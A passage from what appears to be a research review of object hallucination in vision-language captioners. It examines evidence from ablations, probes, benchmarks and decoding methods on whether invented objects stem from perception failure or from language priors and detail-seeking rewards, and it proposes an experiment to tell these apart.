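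They then removed parts of the TopDown captioner one at a time. The full version invented an object in 10.8 per cent of captions, compared with 14.2 per cent without attention and 25.7 per cent without the spatial feature maps. Errors tended to agree with the classifier in the versions that made fewer of them, and with the language model in the versions that made more. Another captioner, FC, showed a similar shift during training, from more language-like errors to more image-like ones.

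A language-like error may reflect a lack of visual information rather than a failure to use it. The version without spatial feature maps had less visual information, and it was among the versions whose errors were more language-like. A captioner that gets little information from the image has to rely on which words usually go together. Embellishment would produce similar errors, since the best guess about an unseen object also comes from context. An image-like error is more informative because it means the visual features themselves indicated the wrong object.

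Rohrbach and colleagues also tested the captioners on images with pairs of objects that never appeared together in training. Image consistency fell, while language consistency was similar across all versions. They did not compare these scores for captioners with and without CIDEr training, so we can't tell whether the extra errors after that training were more like a language model's.

### Asking about an object the model has invented

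If a model mentions a television in a caption and then answers "no" when asked whether there is one, it probably had the information to avoid the error. Sun and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model answered "no" for about 10 per cent of all the objects it had mentioned, real or invented, so the figure doesn't directly give the share of invented objects that the model can reject.

Results from HalluScope, a question benchmark by Khayatan and colleagues, allow a rough estimate. The benchmark has two sets of 3,000 images, with four questions about each image. For a baseball scene that contains a bat, three of the questions are whether there is a bat, a statue, or a baseball cap. The cap is absent but plausible, because caps often appear with the other objects in the scene. The fourth question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", and the right response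 is to reject the premise. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the set whose objects come from COCO's labels.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
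| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |

When asked about plausible objects that are absent from an image, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers "yes" 45 per cent of the time, so a "yes" about an object it has just hallucinated gives little information. A "no" is more informative, because the model wrongly answers "no" for only about 5 per cent of objects that are present.

Suppose that 14 of every 100 objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions are invented, which is close to its usual per-object CHAIR score. If the model wrongly answers "no" for 5 per cent of the 86 real objects, that accounts for four or five of the ten "no" answers. The rest concern invented objects, so the model rejects about 40 per cent of its inventions when asked about them. If all ten answers concern invented objects, the figure is about 70 per cent. It would also be higher if CHAIR wrongly counted some real objects among the 14. These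 numbers come from different images and object lists, but they suggest that LLaVA-1.5 could have avoided a large part of its invented objects.

That still doesn't prove embellishment. A question names the object and prompts the model to look for it, which may bring out information that the model didn't extract while writing the caption. Sun and colleagues think LLaVA-1.5 answers such questions well partly because its fine-tuning included prompts in that format. They also didn't vary the reward, so the language prior could explain these errors equally well.

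Asking a model to look again is less reliable than asking a fresh question. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), a study of visual symbols and drawing in vision-language models, cites work by Shi and colleagues in which models claim to re-examine an image without doing so.

HalluScope's false-premise questions give clearer evidence that a model can accept a claim it would deny if asked directly. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denies that a plausible but absent object is present in 54.6 per cent of images, but rejects the false premise in only 6.3 per cent. So in at least 48 per cent of images, it denies the object when asked directly but accepts a question that assumes the object is there. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the minimum is about 17 per cent. The question prompts the error here, but a reward for detail might have a similar effect.

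Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from language priors and the prompt, because the models recognize present objects and reject unrelated ones with high accuracy. They say this accuracy is always above 85 per cent, but Molmo rejected only 76.5 per cent of unrelated objects in the other image set. More importantly, a statue at a baseball game is easy to reject, while telling a batter's helmet from a baseball cap takes finer vision. Some errors on plausible objects could therefore be perception failures.

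### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can test for visual information without relying on the model's answers by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether, for example, a television is present. If the probe is right on images where the caption is wrong, the information was in those vectors. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), a study of visual reasoning, cites research suggesting that some perceptual limitations arise in the language part even when the encoder's representations are adequate.

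The model's own probabilities also contain some of this information. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each object in a caption the uncertainty score

$$-\log p(o \mid \text{image, preceding words}).$$

An object with probability 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with probability 0.2 scores 1.61. Invented objects mostly had high scores, and real ones were more common at low scores. A captioner that left out its least certain objects would therefore avoid many errors. But a high score doesn't always reflect weak visual evidence, because it also occurs when the model splits probability between two good words, such as "couch" and "sofa".

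Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to detect invented objects from the model's hidden states in two runs, one with the image and one without. They report that using the classifier during text generation substantially reduces hallucination. The hidden states evidently contain some information that helps predict hallucination, but the classifier may be detecting uncertainty or weak dependence on the image rather than information that a particular object is absent.

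Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, make the stronger claim that the language model suppresses visual information without losing it. To trace how an answer forms, they convert the model's state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In one example, they asked LLaVA-NeXT whether there was a TV in an image that had none. "No" and "yes" swapped ranks several times in the middle layers, and "yes" ranked higher at the end. This is consistent with suppression, but it is one question about one image, and "no" may rank high in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the image. Asking the same question about an image with a TV would help to test that possibility.

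They also give a mathematical argument about image tokens, often in the background, that attract nearly all of the model's attention. A token does receive almost all the attention if its vector is large enough and points in the right direction. But their argument that such tokens store the suppressed visual facts rests on an approximation they state without deriving.

Their decoding method, ACE, provides better evidence because it doesn't change the model's parameters. It pastes an out-of-place object into the background, such as a car on a soccer field, and compares how the model processes the original and edited pictures. It then strengthens the visual features that stay the same and penalizes next-word predictions that barely differ between the two. On LLaVA-1.5, ACE lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 48.3 to 40.4 per cent. In a separate comparison, GPT-4V rated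 the captions slightly more detailed with ACE, at 6.08 out of 10 instead of 5.84, so ACE probably didn't reduce errors just by making captions less detailed. The model must have been able to avoid some of its errors without retraining.

ACE also made the model more cautious when answering questions. Half of POPE's questions concern present objects, so it is possible to work out how often the model said yes from its accuracy $A$ and its F1 score:

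$$H = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad F = H + 1 - 2A.$$

On the questions about plausible absent objects, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 84.7 per cent and F1 from 81.0 to 82.6. These figures imply that "yes" answers fell from 84 to 73 per cent for present objects and from 24 to 4 per cent for absent ones. Sensitivity rose from 1.71 to 2.42, and the criterion from −0.16 to 0.60. ACE therefore produces many more "no" answers, but it also makes the model better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, which is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' claim that it doesn't simply produce more "no" answers. Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from the second picture, which the original model didn't have for comparison.

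### Changing the image

Erasing an object and asking for a new caption tests whether the model's mention of that object depended on the image. If the fork is erased from a photograph and the new caption still includes a fork, the mention probably came from context. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this idea to visual illusions by altering the picture so that the right answer changes. Many models kept their original answer. The paper lists language priors among the possible causes, along with low resolution and poorly separated visual features. A model may therefore repeat an answer because it didn't detect the change or because the change didn't affect what it wrote. Asking directly about the erased object would help to distinguish these two explanations.

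The results of changing the background are harder to interpret. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a model captions an image of a couch and a television at the side of a road and mentions two bicycles that aren't there. After a skier is pasted in, the caption still includes the couch and television, but the bicycles are replaced by a nonexistent pool and two bowls. Xiao and colleagues take this change as a sign that the bicycles were hallucinated. ACE's penalty instead treats predictions that hardly change as hallucinations. Both approaches can be right about different errors, since a guess based on the scene may change with the scene, while a fixed habit may not. Neither response shows whether the model could see that the bicycles were absent.

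Removing the image measures how much of a caption the model could have written from language alone. Sun and colleagues did this for one caption by LLaVA-1.5. They gave the model the same words without the image and compared its next-word probabilities at each step with those it produced with the image, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Many words had low values, and words at the start of a sentence depended more on the image than later ones. A claim with a low value can still be true. After "a plate of food and a", the model might predict "fork" with or without the image, even when there is a fork. A more useful test would compare the values for real and invented objects across many captions. Models may also confidently describe images that are absent, according to work by Asadi and colleagues cited in *A Heart Means Recursion*.

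Raising the image resolution should reduce errors about small objects if the encoder couldn't resolve them. But resolution also changes how the model distributes its attention. *SemVink* (2025) found that models could recognize hidden content in optical illusions after the images were shrunk. At high resolution, their attention went mostly to background detail. So an error that remains at higher resolution could still be a perception failure, though it is better evidence of one if the error disappears and the model hasn't also become more cautious.

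### Removing the influence of earlier words

Some errors come from what the model has already written. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by blocking TopDown from naming any COCO object that wasn't in the image, then comparing these captions with its normal ones. After an invented object, the remaining words differed 47.3 per cent of the time. One perception failure, such as an invented cat, can therefore lead the model to invent a chair or make other errors about objects it could have judged correctly.

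The masking example by Feng and colleagues, in which LLaVA-1.5's count of people fell from five to four without the first sentence, points the same way. It is only one image, so they also developed a method for writing whole captions with less influence from earlier words. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes several short facts about the image in parallel. A score based on its internal states favours facts that differ from each other.
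2. A program selects ten facts that are probable and don't repeat each other.
3. The model combines these into a caption, with the image still available.

They compared this method with normal greedy decoding on 500 images, using precision and recall scores based on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. Higher is better for both. The table shows results for the middle of three settings for how many vectors the method compares at a time.

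| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.78 → 28.87 | 26.07 → 26.48 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 28.07 → 28.43 | 25.86 → 26.07 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.26 → 26.10 | 26.20 → 27.08 |

Recall rose for all three models while precision barely changed, which fits Feng and colleagues' argument that more detail need not mean more hallucination. But the differences are very small, and it's hard to say how many false claims a tenth of a point represents. The measures also use the same kind of CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5. If that encoder confuses a window with a television, the measures may count the mistake as correct. The comparison is therefore better for finding errors caused by earlier words than errors caused by the encoder.

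The method also doesn't isolate the effect of earlier words, because it changes the prompt to ask for a random fact about the image and gives the model a second chance to check the facts. A cleaner test would use the same prompt and check each claim with and without the preceding text. This matters for detail-seeking rewards because a model that writes more has more earlier text that can mislead it.

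### Training on details the encoder can't resolve

Suppose an encoder shrinks every photograph to 336 pixels across and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide. A wristwatch 30 pixels wide in a photograph 1,680 pixels across shrinks to 6 pixels, less than half the width of a patch. If the training caption mentions the watch, the model can learn to predict it only from context, perhaps from the person's suit. It may then mention watches in other photographs of people in suits.

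This kind of error has features of both categories. The model can't see the watch, but training has taught it to make the claim. Either sharper images or less detailed training captions could prevent the error. A detail-seeking reward could strengthen the habit if it compares claims with a reference caption from a person or model that saw the watch clearly.

*HallE-Control* (2023) provides a way to vary how much a model relies on such inferences without changing the encoder. The language model produces a vector $e$ just before it chooses a word, and the method replaces this with

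$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e.$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, and the user sets $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to −1 restricts the model to what the image shows, and setting it to +1 lets the model mention objects it infers. Training uses $\varepsilon = -1$ for captions that contain only information from the image.

Testing a range of values for $\varepsilon$ would show how $H$ and $F$ change together. If lowering $\varepsilon$ removes mostly invented objects and few real ones, the vector $e$ must contain information that distinguishes them. If lowering it removes both at the rate expected for a constant sensitivity, it only makes the model less likely to mention any object. *HallE-Control* reports coverage and caption length alongside CHAIR, which makes this check easier than in papers that report only hallucination.

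### What a frozen encoder rules out

Several of the training experiments, including *ClaimDiff-RL*, kept the vision encoder frozen, so differences between the resulting models can't come from the encoder.

However, training can change how well the rest of the model uses the encoder's vectors. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 74.5 on HRBench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images. After supervised fine-tuning on long captions with the encoder frozen, it scored 53.5. Reinforcement learning with the relative reward brought the score back up to 66.5, while whole-caption scoring without a reference raised it only to 57.5. Some of the loss may come from format, since a model trained to write long captions may be worse at giving short answers.

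A frozen encoder rules out only one kind of perception failure, because the model may still have become worse at extracting information from the encoder's vectors. The most useful evidence combines a probe of the encoder with a direct question to the model.

| Encoder probe | Direct question | Likely source of an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to show that it is absent | Model says it is present | The encoder lost the information |
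| Shows that it is absent | Model says it is present | The language part doesn't use the information |
| Shows that it is absent | Model says it is absent | The model could have avoided the claim |

Embellishment would produce the pattern in the last row, but the language prior can produce it too. Only changing the reward can show which is responsible. The second row should also be read cautiously, since a model may be biased toward answering yes.

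### What current benchmarks record

To separate the two causes, a benchmark would have to record which objects a caption names, which it leaves out, how long it is, and whether the model recognizes the same objects when asked.

| Benchmark | Presence of mentioned objects | Omissions | Length | Recognition when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 80 object classes | No | No | No |
| POPE | No captions | No | No | Yes |
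| AMBER | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate part |
| Object HalBench | Yes | Only in the added F1 | No | No |
| MMHal-Bench | In answers only | No | No | Partly |
| OpenCHAIR | Any object | No | No | No |
| DCScore | All claims | Yes, as part of recall | No | No |
| CaptionQA | Indirectly | Yes | No | No, another model answers |
| CapArena | Only through preferences | Only through preferences | In *BalCapRL*'s results | No |
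| *ClaimDiff-RL*'s 160 images | All claims | Yes | No | No |
| HalluScope | No captions | No | No | Yes |

None of these benchmarks separates embellishment from perception failure. AMBER comes closest for captions because it also has yes/no questions, but it scores the captions and the answers separately. A model could therefore get the same scores whether it rejects most of the objects it invented when asked about them or accepts all of them. HalluScope is meant to separate weak vision from language priors, but it doesn't measure which objects a model mentions without being asked.

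### An experiment that could separate them

The comparison would train two copies of one captioner. One copy would get a detail-seeking reward, and the other would get the same amount of training with a reward that also penalizes false claims. The original and both copies would then describe the same images with the same prompt and decoding settings. The images should include unfamiliar scenes, since guesses based on context are more likely to be wrong there.

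People, or a judge model that had no part in the training, check every claim in every caption. For each image, the researchers also list objects that are present and plausible objects that are absent, then add every object mentioned in any caption. They ask each model about each object in a new conversation, so that it can't see its earlier caption. They use the questions about objects that no caption mentions to measure how often a model says yes regardless of the image.

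The results for captions and questions would then point to different explanations:

| Change in captions after the detail reward | Change in answers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More absent objects, same sensitivity | None | Embellishment, where the model can still reject the new objects |
| More absent objects, lower sensitivity | Lower sensitivity | Training made the model worse at using the image |
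| More absent objects, same sensitivity | More "yes" answers, same sensitivity | Training made the model readier to claim objects in general |

The results for individual objects matter as well. Suppose an image shows a window, and the model's caption calls it a television only after training with the detail reward. If both the original and trained versions say yes when asked whether the image contains a television, the reward led the model to mention the television, but neither version could tell that it was a window.

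With 500 images and ten absent candidates for each, the experiment could detect an increase in falsely named objects from 10 to 12 per cent, assuming that errors within an image are fairly independent. Repeating the training several times with each reward would show how much of any difference between the rewards comes from chance. If the encoder isn't frozen, the researchers would also need to probe it before and after training. Captioning copies of the images with certain objects erased would show whether the detail reward makes captions depend less on the picture.

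Ye, Yang, Tang and their colleagues used parts of this design in their studies of detail rewards, but they didn't ask the trained models about the hallucinated objects in their captions. Khayatan and colleagues tested both captions and yes/no answers before and after training, but their training discouraged hallucination instead of rewarding detail, and their questions weren't about the objects in the captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares models trained from the same checkpoint with different rewards, and counts their false claims and omissions on the same 160 images. Asking those models about every object in their captions, and about a matched set of objects the captions don't mention, would supply much of the missing evidence without another training run.
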